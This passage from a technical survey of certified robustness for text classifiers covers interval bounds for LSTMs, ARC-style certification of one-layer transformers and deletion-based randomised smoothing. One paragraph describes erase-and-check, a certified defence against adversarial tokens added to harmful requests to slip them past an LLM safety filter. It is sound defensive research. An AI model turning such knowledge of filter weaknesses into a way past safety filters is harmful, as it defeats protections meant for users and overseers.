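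Despite this disadvantage, POPQORN certified over five times as many sentences as ARC on the normally trained network. This suggests that many of ARC's failures there come from its use of intervals rather than from the network. Linear bounds are not guaranteed to have this advantage, though. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, they certified at most 0.6% of sentences on a different normally trained LSTM.

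### What intervals cannot prove

Better training might still close the remaining gap while keeping intervals. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit to this, even for a classifier of points on a line. Suppose that the points −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one, and that the label should change halfway between neighbouring points, at −1 and 1. The function

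$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|$$

has the right sign everywhere. For inputs within a distance $r$ of 0, its smallest value is $1-r$, so it is robust for every $r$ below 1. Interval arithmetic bounds both ReLU terms by $[0, r]$ and ignores that only one of them can be positive at a time. Its lower bound is therefore $1-2r$, and it can't certify a radius of 0.5 or more.

Changing the network can't solve this completely. Any network that is correct on all three regions must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, interval analysis of some smaller range strictly between them also includes that output. So every such network has a range inside (−1, 1) on which it is correct but interval analysis can't prove it.

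The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If the labels alternate at points two units apart, no such network can have interval certificates of radius 0.5 around nine or more points. One hidden layer is enough for full robustness on any number of points if the robustness doesn't have to be provable with intervals.

Other results are more encouraging. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that ReLU networks with almost exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends this to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh used in LSTMs. These results are compatible with the impossibility results of Mirman and colleagues because they allow a small approximation error, whereas the impossible cases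 involve regions that reach right up to the point where the label changes. Texts with different labels don't have to lie so close together, so a classifier with near-exact interval bounds may well exist for them.

Wang and colleagues' construction of such a network grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists, even starting from a network that is already robust. But this result is about handling every continuous function, whereas training only needs a network that works for a particular task. The theorems also cover feed-forward networks but not LSTMs, which multiply gates by states. They don't give a maximum for the accuracy that ARC could certify.

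Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain why tight intervals tend to reduce accuracy. They define tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval bounds. For example, if a network computes $a+b$ and $a-b$ and then adds them, $b$ cancels and the result is $2a$. If both inputs can vary by $\pm r$, the output varies by $\pm 2r$, but interval propagation bounds the two terms separately and gives $\pm 4r$, so the tightness is 0.5.

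Interval bounds are exact for a two-layer linear network only if no input raises an output through one neuron and lowers it through another. This severely restricts what the network can compute. For example, if no weight is zero and the combined weight matrix is 100-by-100, only 199 of its 10,000 signs can be chosen freely.

In randomly initialised linear networks, tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers. An LSTM that reads 20 words applies the same weights 20 times, so tightness may fall similarly as sentences get longer. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, training with interval bounds raised tightness almost to 1, while training without them barely raised it. The low certified accuracy of the HotFlip-trained LSTMs fits this pattern.

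### Tighter bounds for recurrent networks

Linear bounds solve the problem with $1-|x|$. For $x$ between $-r$ and $r$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+r)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(-x+r)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $x$ and leaves $r$, so the lower bound on the function is $1-r$, its true minimum. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be represented by a network for which linear bounds are exact. Intervals can't achieve this in general.

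Linear bounds have limits too, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show. In one of their examples, the first part of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The second part computes

$$|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

which is at least 1 for every pair the network can reach but 0 at (1, 1). A convex region that contains two points also contains everything between them, so any method that encloses the reachable pairs in such a region gives a lower bound of 0 or less.

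They prove that this error can be arbitrarily large even with the tightest possible convex region at every layer. Considering a fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem, nor does replacing ReLU with sigmoid or tanh. ARC's joins have the same weakness, because they fill the gap between two groups of states. Better convex shapes could reduce the error but couldn't always eliminate it.

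Better shapes could still help ARC considerably. In the earlier example of two groups of states with swapped ranges, the joined box allowed the coordinates to sum to between 2 and 24. A polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, can also include the constraint that the sum lies between 11 and 14.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents Prover, which uses polyhedra to certify LSTMs. For each input, Prover computes how far its bounds fall short of a certificate, backpropagates gradients of this shortfall through the time steps, and adjusts the polyhedra to reduce it. A version of ARC based on polyhedra would also need a way to join them without losing most of the precision they add.

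Another way to tighten bounds is to split a difficult case into easier ones. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds. If these fail to certify an input, the method selects a neuron that seems to affect the result strongly, divides its range into two parts and computes tighter bounds for each. It certifies the input if both parts pass. Otherwise it splits further, up to a limit.

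The test of splitting used small LSTMs that read images of digits as sequences. For each image, it increased the allowed perturbation in increments of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then tried splitting at that size. With 8 hidden units, splitting recovered the certificate for 38 of 49 images when the LSTM read each image in two steps, but only 15 of 50 when it read each in seven. With 32 units and seven steps, splitting recovered 8 of 50. A recovered certificate may extend the provable perturbation by as little as one increment.

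ARC's LSTMs have 100 hidden units and read whole sentences, so the splitting approach would have to scale much further to handle them. Each split can double the number of parts, so computation grows exponentially in the worst case, and a fixed number of splits removes less of the total error as sequences get longer.

For text, it may be better to split the specification instead of a neuron's range. For example, one could run ARC separately for each choice of deleted words, which would avoid joins between texts with different deletions. Splitting on every choice of edits amounts to enumeration, which has no loose bounds but takes the most computation.

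Tighter bounds are less clearly useful in training. Mao, Müller and colleagues report that training with intervals consistently works better than training with more precise bounds, and they cite earlier work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that more precise bounds create. The best methods for images train with intervals on smaller regions that don't cover every permitted input. The resulting networks have looser interval bounds but perform better overall. A text version could train on smaller synonym boxes, but it would probably need tighter bounds than intervals for the final certificate.

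### Which edits ARC can handle

Each row of the table covers one type of edit. "Tight" means that loose bounds cause a loss of at most about five points after ARC training.

| Edit | Expressible | Affordable | Tightly bounded | Tested with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | yes | yes | yes, for up to three swaps in a sentence | yes, on sentences and long reviews |
| Stop-word deletion | yes | yes | yes on LSTMs, no on Tree-LSTMs | yes, on sentences |
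| Duplication | yes | yes | yes on LSTMs for budgets up to two, probably looser beyond | yes, on sentences |
| Film-review phrase rules | yes | yes, but every new rule can double the work | yes | yes, in one specification |
| Insertion from a short list | yes | yes | unknown | no |
| Insertion of any vocabulary word | yes, with a very long list | yes | unlikely | no |
| Swap of adjacent words | yes | yes on LSTMs, no rule for Tree-LSTMs | unknown | no |
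| Free reordering of a whole text | only with a separate rule for each length | yes with boxes, no with separate orders | unlikely with boxes | no |
| Consistent renaming of a character | only with a window that covers every mention | yes | unknown | no |
| Keyboard typos | yes | yes | unknown | no |

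## Attention models and texts that change length

Most current language models are transformers. They combine information from different words through attention instead of passing a state from each word to the next. From each word's embedding, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position $n$ is a weighted average of the values,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\frac{e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_n \cdot k_j}},$$

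in which a word has more weight if its key fits the query at position $n$. This is the formula for a decoder-only transformer, such as the GPT models, where each position uses only itself and earlier positions. In a bidirectional transformer, such as BERT, the sums run over the whole text. A layer usually has several heads, which compute averages of this kind side by side with different weights.

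A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms, so transformers need another source of information about word order. Many add a position encoding $p_i$ to the embedding of the $i$-th word.

Deletions and insertions shift later words, so the network receives different vectors for words that nobody edited. Attention also makes each output depend directly on all the earlier words. ARC's recursion keeps only the latest state of an LSTM, but a transformer has no such single state.

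### Deleting any subset of words

In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) certified an attention model whose word vectors contain no position encodings, so deleting a word doesn't change the vectors of the others. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

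Their certificate concerns confidence instead of the label. If $\hat y$ is the model's prediction for $x$, then no text $x'$ made by deleting words may raise the probability of that prediction:

$$P(\hat y \mid x') \le P(\hat y \mid x).$$

Models often violate this condition. For the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy", one model was 86.4% confident that it entails "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting some words of the premise raised its confidence to 91.9%. In a fifth of the test examples from SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, one can delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence. A certificate of this kind doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because the condition allows confidence to fall far enough to change it.

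The proof has to cover every subset of deleted words. For each hypothesis word $i$, the model computes a weighted average of the premise vectors $b_1, \dots, b_J$. Deleting a set $D$ of premise words removes their weights and scales up the others, so that the new weights $w'_{ij}$ again sum to 1. In each coordinate,

$$\min_j b_j \;\le\; \sum_{j \notin D} w'_{ij}\, b_j \;\le\; \max_j b_j.$$

One box therefore covers all the subsets. Its bounds are exact in each coordinate because, with no limit on the number of deletions, a permitted deletion can remove every word except the one with the largest or smallest value.

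The model also computes a vector $g_j$ for each premise word and adds these vectors up. Their coordinates are always positive, so deleting words can only lower the sum. It is smallest when one word remains and largest when one word is missing:

$$\min_r g_r \;\le\; \sum_{j \notin D} g_j \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j - \min_r g_r.$$

If a coordinate has the values 0.5, 1 and 2, the full sum is 3.5, and the sum after a deletion lies between 0.5 and 3. Interval bound propagation then takes both sets of bounds through the remaining layers.

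The SNLI results cover only examples that the model predicts correctly. "Search" is the share of these for which a beam search found no deletion that raises confidence, and "verified" is the share with a proof that no such deletion exists.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Search (%) | Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.09 | 23.76 | 5.48 |
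| With interval bounds | 75.51 | 19.26 | 18.36 |

On sequences of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could also check every deletion. The model trained with interval bounds satisfied the condition on 20.68% of these examples, and the method proved it for 19.29%, so nearly all the examples it could not prove were real violations. The adversarially trained model satisfied the condition more often, on 31.90%, but the method could prove it for only 5.13%. As with LSTMs, adversarial training can improve a model without making it easier to certify.

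Verifying 300 examples took 3 seconds, while exhaustive search took more than 12 hours, even with a limit of 200,000 model runs per example. On MNLI, a dataset with longer premises, training with interval bounds raised verified accuracy from 7.77% to 17.44%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 60.00% to 44.95%.

Welbl and colleagues saw two obstacles to doing the same for BERT. Interval bounds loosen with each of its many layers, and BERT splits some words into several pieces, so deleting one word can remove several input units. BERT's position encodings are a further obstacle.

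### Words in new positions

Zhang's thesis extends ARC to decoder-only transformers with one layer. The same work appears in a preprint by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, where the method has the name ARC-Tran. It handles shifted positions by keeping the word and its position apart until the recursion knows both. With $t_j$ for the embedding of the $j$-th original word, the vector for that word at position $i$ of the edited text is

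$$e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i.$$

Suppose "the" has the embedding 0.1, and the encodings of the first two positions are 0 and 0.5. In "to the", the network receives $e_{2,2} = 0.6$ for "the". Deleting "to" moves "the" to the first position, so the network receives $e_{1,2} = 0.1$ instead. A program that kept using 0.6 would compute a state that no permitted text produces and leave out the state that the deletion produces, so its certificates could be wrong.

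ARC already tracks $i$ and $j$ for each of its sets, so this correction adds no new sets. For a plain LSTM, $i$ was redundant, but here it selects the position encoding. For example, the fifth word can be in position 5, 6 or 7, depending on whether there are zero, one or two duplications before it.

### What happens if ARC stores all past keys

The simplest way to handle attention would be to store the keys and values of all words read so far. This makes memory use grow by another factor of the text's length and loosens the bounds.

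Zhang and colleagues use the text "A B" to explain the second problem, where "a" can replace "A", "b" can replace "B", and the budget is one. After exactly one substitution, the text is "A b" or "a B". If the keys of "A" and "B" are 0 and those of "a" and "b" are 1, the two possible lists of keys are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The smallest box around them is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains (1, 1), the keys of "a b", even though that text needs two substitutions. The sum of the keys is 1 in both permitted texts, but within the box it can be anything from 0 to 2.

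ARC avoids this with an LSTM because it puts the box around the state after both words, which already reflects the combined effect of each text's edits. For attention, ARC could track the last $k$ transformations instead of one, but this would multiply the running time by a factor that grows like $L^{k-1}$ for a text of $L$ words.

### Attention as two recurrences

Zhang and colleagues instead compute the attention formula one word at a time. Fix the last query $q_n$ and write $s_i = q_n \cdot k_i$ for the score of word $i$. With the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, define $g_1 = s_1$, $f_1 = v_1$ and, for $i > 1$,

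$$g_i = \log\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big),$$

$$f_i = v_i\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) + f_{i-1}\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and $f_i$ is the weighted average so far. Each new word's weight in the average is its share of the new total weight, so $f_n$ equals the output of the attention formula.

For two words, $g_1 = s_1$, and the first sigmoid is

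$$\sigma(s_2 - s_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_1 - s_2}} = \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}},$$

which is exactly the attention weight of the second word. The other sigmoid gives the weight of the first. With scores 0 and log 3 and values 2 and 6, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so $f_2 = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5$ and $g_2 = \log 4$. A third word with score log 4 and value 1 gets half of the new total weight, so $f_3 = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3$. The original formula gives the same result: (1·2 + 3·6 + 4·1)/8 = 3.

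ARC can now store a box for $f$ and $g$ instead of a list of boxes for all earlier keys and values. The interval step needs some care because the two sigmoids always sum to 1, and interval arithmetic ignores this. If $v_i$ and $f_{i-1}$ are both exactly 10 and each sigmoid lies in [0.4, 0.6], the average is 10, but the formula above gives [8, 12]. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite it in two ways,

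$$f_i = f_{i-1} + (v_i - f_{i-1})\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}),$$

$$f_i = v_i + (f_{i-1} - v_i)\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i),$$

and intersect the two resulting intervals. In this example, both give exactly 10.

The two rewritten forms do not always give a tighter interval than the original formula. If $v_i$ lies in [2, 3], $f_{i-1}$ in [0, 1] and both sigmoids in [0.4, 0.6], intersecting the intervals from the rewritten forms gives [0.4, 2.6], while the original formula gives [0.8, 2.4]. All three intervals are valid, so a program could intersect them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest zonotopes as a better solution, since one sigmoid always falls when the other rises.

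### The last word's query

Every score $s_i$ depends on $q_n$, the last word's query, so the recurrences cannot process the first word without it. An ordinary recurrent network that reads from left to right does not have that query when it starts. The equivalence in the preprint's title therefore holds for one output position whose query is already known.

In certification, the last word and its position can change too. If the last word has one synonym and the user permits two duplications, there are two possible last words and three possible text lengths, so there are up to six queries. A certifier can run the recursion separately for each query or enclose them all in one box. Separate runs take more time, but a box makes both factors in $q_n \cdot k_i$ uncertain.

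*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies the worst-case output of a single attention head, measured along one direction. If the query varies and each word's vector can lie anywhere in a box, computing the worst case is NP-hard even with two words. An algorithm can compute it exactly in polynomial time if the query is fixed, or for any query if each word has a finite list of substitutes.

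Ataei's results assume a fixed number of words, but the reason a fixed query helps also applies to edits that change the length. Take a model with one head whose output goes straight to a linear last layer. Let $h_i$ be the wrong label's lead according to word $i$ alone, with any constant terms included. The model's overall lead for the wrong label is then

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} h_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

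The denominator is positive, so the classifier is correct if the numerator is negative. For a fixed query, each term of the numerator depends only on one word and its position. A recursion with ARC's edit counts, run once for each possible query, could therefore find the largest possible numerator exactly, even with deletions and duplications. The argument does not extend to models with several heads, because each head has its own denominator. It also does not extend to models with further nonlinear layers.

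### Deeper and bidirectional networks

A second attention layer needs the first layer's output at every position, and each position has its own query. The values of $f$ and $g$ for one query do not determine the output for another. Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers, and compare two texts of two words each:

| Text | Keys | Values | $f$ and $g$ for query 1 | $f$ for query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
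| first | 0, log 3 | 2, 6 | 5, log 4 | 5.6 |
| second | log 2, log 2 | 4, 6 | 5, log 4 | 5 |

After two words, both texts have the same state for query 1. But if the third word has query 2, the network needs to distinguish the texts.

One could run a new recursion for every position. For a single text of 20 words, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps instead of 20, which may be practical. But the second layer would then receive a separate box for each position, so the analysis would again include the impossible text "a b". The two recurrences avoid this problem in a one-layer network but not in deeper ones.

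Zhang excludes bidirectional transformers because of what the thesis calls "loop-like structures". In BERT, the first word's state depends on the last word and vice versa. ARC must compute the states for the beginning of a text before it considers later edits, so it can't process such a network from left to right. A decoder-only transformer has no such loop. Neither does a Bi-LSTM, because its two halves read the text separately.

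The exclusion seems unnecessary for a one-layer model. The last position of a bidirectional transformer averages over the same words as that of a decoder-only one, so the same recurrences would compute its output. The loop matters from the second layer on, where the network uses first-layer states that already depend on later words.

### The prototype

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on SST2 with up to two duplications and two synonym swaps. Their transformer has one layer with two attention heads, and two further layers turn its final state into a prediction. The first four rows show this network, and the last two repeat the LSTM's results for comparison.

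| Network | Training | Ordinary (%) | Certified (%) | Exhaustive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Normal | 79.90 | 9.06 | 63.32 |
| Transformer | Random augmentation | 80.51 | 8.95 | 67.33 |
| Transformer | HotFlip augmentation | 79.79 | 14.22 | 71.22 |
| Transformer | ARC | 79.19 | 64.80 | 72.71 |
| LSTM | Normal | 84.6 | 0.6 | 55.1 |
| LSTM | ARC | 80.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |

ARC training lowers the transformer's ordinary accuracy by less than a point. It raises exhaustive accuracy only 1.5 points above that of HotFlip augmentation, so its main benefit is more certificates.

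The ARC-trained transformer's certified accuracy is 6.1 points higher than the LSTM's. The lead looks larger in the preprint, which uses the LSTM's uncorrected figure of 55.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer may be more robust or easier to verify. After ARC training, the figures support only the explanation that it is more robust. Real errors reduce the transformer's score by 6.5 points and the LSTM's by 16.2, but loose bounds reduce the transformer's by 7.9 and the LSTM's by 5.3. Among normally trained networks, the transformer does look easier to verify, since ARC certifies about 14% of its robust predictions and only 1% of the LSTM's.

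Duplicating a word may do less harm to an attention-weighted average than to an LSTM's recurrent state. If 20 words have equal attention weights, duplicating one raises its share from 1/20 to 2/21, while an LSTM applies its whole update a second time. But the comparison covers only one specification on one dataset, and the normally trained transformer's ordinary accuracy is 4.7 points below the LSTM's. The experiment did not include deletions, although the position-shift example in the preprint uses one.

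The prototype also omits layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales each vector by its own mean and spread. Including it would require interval arithmetic to divide one uncertain quantity by another that depends on it. The recurrences are slow too, because they must process the words in order, whereas ordinary attention processes all positions at once with matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

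### Deterministic certificates since the prototype

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, certified a more realistic one-layer transformer, with layer normalisation and rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. They asked when a fixed text prevents the string after it from changing the model's output. The input consists of the fixed text, a free string up to a set length, and a fixed last token. A certificate proves that the model's next token is the same for every free string.

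The proof uses an upper bound $W$ on how much any token's score can differ between two free strings. It compares $W$ with the top-scoring token's lead over the second for one sampled string. If $W$ is less than half this lead, the same token scores highest for every free string. For example, if the lead is 4 and $W$ is less than 2, the top score can fall by less than 2 and any other score can rise by less than 2, so the top token stays ahead.

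This definition permits arbitrary insertions in one place, which would require an enormous replacement list in ARC. Because the last token is fixed, the final query also always comes from the same word. In the experiments, however, the free string could only be a reordering of a given string, so its length did not vary. Stambler and colleagues report that their bounds extend to deeper models but become too loose to be useful.

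Other recent work reaches larger networks but keeps the number of words fixed. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the bounds on the products inside attention. When $x$ and $y$ lie in known intervals, many planes bound the product $xy$ from below or above. Their method chooses the planes for each input to tighten the final bound, and it verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not. It covers small changes to a fixed list of embeddings, so it does not apply directly to a text with an extra word. Huang, Wei and colleagues also note that exact verification does not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT.

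Ataei tested certificates on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The bounds were tighter than those of common linear methods on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But each certificate covers only changes to a single head's inputs, so together they do not certify the model's prediction for an edited text. The deterministic edit-distance certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow the text's length to change, but they cover convolutional networks.

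As of December 2026, deterministic methods that bound a transformer's internal computation under edits that change length appear to be limited to one-layer models. Methods that treat the network as a black box can handle much larger models. Randomised certificates, including those in *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025), take this approach, but their guarantees are probabilistic.

A deterministic alternative exists for one task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check, which deletes up to $d$ tokens from a request in every permitted way and flags the request if a safety filter flags any of the resulting texts. If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the deletions restores the original, so the procedure catches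 the altered request whenever the filter catches the original. This guarantee holds for any filter architecture.

Certified accuracy on a set of harmful requests was 100% when the filter was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 92% when it was Llama 2, the largest model in these experiments. Llama 2's answers vary at random, so its guarantee concerns the probability of detection. The certificate covers only harmful requests, and a filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so Kumar and colleagues separately measured accuracy on safe requests. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, that accuracy was 98% with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

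Checking additions at the end of a request takes only $d + 1$ runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every subset of up to $d$ tokens. For a request of 40 tokens and $d = 4$, that is 102,091 texts, so computing time becomes the limit again.

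## Certificates for arbitrary insertions, deletions and reorderings

ARC requires a list of permitted edits. The main alternative instead certifies every text within a given distance of the original, whatever edits produce it.

### Distance in place of a list

The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It can count characters or words, and here it counts words unless stated otherwise. With $|x|$ for the length of $x$, and $x'$ and $z'$ for the texts $x$ and $z$ without their first words,

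$$d(x,z) = \begin{cases} |x| & \text{if } z \text{ is empty,}\\ |z| & \text{if } x \text{ is empty,}\\ d(x',z') & \text{if the first words are equal,}\\ 1+\min\{d(x',z),\, d(x,z'),\, d(x',z')\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The three terms in the last line stand for deleting, inserting and replacing a word. For example, turning "to the movie" into "the film" takes two edits: deleting "to" and replacing "movie" with "film".

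A certificate of radius $r$ proves that the classifier gives the same label to every text $z$ with $d(x,z) \le r$. It covers a specification if every permitted text is within distance $r$ of $x$. If one use of transformation $T_k$ takes at most $c_k$ edits, a radius of $\sum_k c_k\delta_k$ is enough.

Deleting a word, duplicating a word and replacing a word with a synonym each count as one edit, so a certificate of radius 4 covers two deletions plus two synonym replacements. Swapping two adjacent words counts as two edits, because turning "a b" into "b a" takes two replacements, or a deletion and an insertion. The film-review specification needs a radius of 9: two edits for each of the two phrase replacements, two for deleting "one of", one for the repeated punctuation mark and two for the synonyms.

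### What else lies within the radius

The 20-word sentence from earlier has 2,072 permitted versions with two deletions and two synonym swaps. Replacing exactly four of its words with other entries from a 50,265-entry vocabulary already gives more than 10²² texts, all within a radius of 4. Most are nonsense, but some are fluent and have a different meaning.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, give the example "He likes cat", which is one edit from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate of radius 1 forces the same label on all three. (This is the group that later developed AdaptDel, not the Huang and colleagues who certified synonym replacements in 2019.)

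Such pairs limit the certified radius that even a perfect classifier can have. If a classifier correctly labels two texts that have different labels and are $d$ edits apart, their certified radii must add up to less than $d$. Otherwise some text would lie within both radii and need both labels. "The film is good" and "the film is not good" are one edit apart, so neither can have a certificate of radius 1. Under a specification that doesn't allow inserting or deleting "not", both could have certificates.

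Distance certificates therefore suit tasks in which a few words rarely decide the correct label, such as recognising spam. Huang and colleagues developed theirs for malware detection, where the number of changed bytes roughly reflects an attacker's effort.

### A vote over altered copies

Most of these certificates use randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that votes. Given a text $x$, a program makes many randomly altered copies and runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on each. The label with the most votes is the prediction. With $f_b$ for the base classifier and $z$ for a random copy of $x$, the vote share of label $y$ is

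$$p_y(x) = \Pr[f_b(z) = y].$$

If a small edit to $x$ barely changes the distribution of the copies, it also barely changes the vote shares, so a label with a large enough lead stays ahead. The proof doesn't depend on the base classifier's internal structure, so it also works for deep bidirectional transformers, which ARC can't handle.

The program runs the base classifier on a few thousand random copies, because computing the exact shares would require running it on every possible copy. It then uses a standard statistical bound on the true share, which leaves a small, preset chance that the certificate is wrong.

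### Why random deletion is enough

RS-Del makes its copies by deleting each word independently with the same probability $p$. Although it only deletes words, its certificate covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions.

Suppose $x$ and $z$ differ in one replaced word. Deleting that word from both leaves the same text. Among copies that lack it, label $y$ therefore has the same vote share for both texts, say $A$. Among copies that keep it, the shares may differ, say $B$ for $x$ and $B'$ for $z$. This gives

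$$p_y(x) = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad p_y(z) = pA + (1-p)B'.$$

In the worst case $B = 1$ and $B' = 0$, so the share falls by at most $1-p$. With $r$ replaced words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and the same argument gives

$$p_y(z) \ge p_y(x) - 1 + p^r.$$

Huang and colleagues extend this to mixtures of edits using the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order. Copies that keep only words from this list can come from either text. Replacements are the worst case for a given number of edits, so the bound above holds for all texts within distance $r$.

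A label with more than half of the votes must win, so the certificate holds if $p_y(x) - 1 + p^r > 1/2$. With a deletion rate of 90% and a vote share of 95%, this requires $0.9^r > 0.55$, which is true up to $r = 5$.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius with $p^r$ below one half. The deletion rate therefore sets a ceiling that no classifier can exceed:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius |
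|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 99% | 68 |

A radius of 4 requires deleting at least 84% of the words. A 20-word sentence then keeps about three words on average, and one copy in 32 is empty. The radius of 9 for the film-review rules requires a rate of almost 93%, which leaves one or two words. A classifier seems unlikely to recognise the sentiment of a single sentence from so few words, whereas ARC certified 74.2% of SST2 sentences for those rules.

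### Certified radii for malware and text

Long inputs tolerate much higher deletion rates. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads program files byte by byte. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, its accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, which is one below the maximum possible at that deletion rate but only about 0.06% of a typical file in the dataset. Certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%.

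Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied the method to text and improved it for tasks with more than two labels. If $p_1$ is the winner's vote share and $p_2$ the runner-up's, the winner loses at most $1-p^r$ and the runner-up gains at most as much. The certificate therefore holds if

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2(1-p^r).$$

If the vote shares are 65%, 20% and 15% and the deletion rate is 90%, this gives a radius of 2, compared with 1 if the winner must keep half of the votes.

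The base classifier was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on texts with randomly deleted words. Each prediction used 1,000 copies of the input and each certificate used another 4,000, with a confidence level of 95%. The table gives the result for the best of three deletion rates on each dataset. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable news.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing (%) | Accuracy with CERT-ED (%) | Deletion rate (%) | Median radius |
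|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84 | 93.33 | 80 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47 | 88.26 | 90 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02 | 97.81 | 90 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16 | 98.28 | 90 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22 | 92.07 | 95 | 8 |

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, and both had 90% of their words deleted. Yet the median radius is 6 for emails, which is the ceiling, and only 2 for reviews. Signs of spam probably appear throughout an email, while a review's sentiment can depend on a few words. The ceiling limits the radius on the two datasets with a median of 6, but on IMDB the radius is smaller because the vote is less decisive.

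Huang and colleagues also compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, which hides words behind a mask symbol instead of deleting them and certifies only replacements. Although CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions, its median radius was the same as RanMASK's on four datasets and one edit larger on SatNews. CERT-ED was also about three times as fast, because deletion shortens the copies.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

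A fixed rate is a compromise between short and long texts. At 90%, a 50-word review keeps five words and a 1,000-word review keeps 100, probably more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel raises the rate with the length $n$ of the text:

$$p(n) = \max\Big(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

Texts longer than average keep about $k$ words whatever their length. On IMDB, $k$ is 23 for a minimum rate of 90%, so a 920-word review loses 97.5% of its words.

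This complicates the proof, because inserting a word makes the text longer and so changes the deletion rate for all its words. Copies that lack the new word then no longer have quite the same distribution as copies of the original. Huang and colleagues bound the worst possible effect by solving a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weight and value to fill a limited capacity. Here the items are the possible copies. The solution depends only on the lengths of the two texts, the length of their longest common subsequence and the vote share, so the program can check combinations of edit counts instead of individual texts.

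A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep from the texts in each group. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent and then the mean certified radius, counting misclassified texts as radius 0. Yelp is a collection of reviews with five sentiment labels.

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel, at least 95% | AdaptDel+ |
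|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57 / 0.75 | 56.98 / 0.99 | 48.40 / 1.41 | 56.22 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.26 / 2.35 | 87.99 / 2.86 | 85.25 / 4.26 | 88.06 / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81 / 5.03 | 97.73 / 6.25 | 97.69 / 11.58 | 96.93 / 12.35 |
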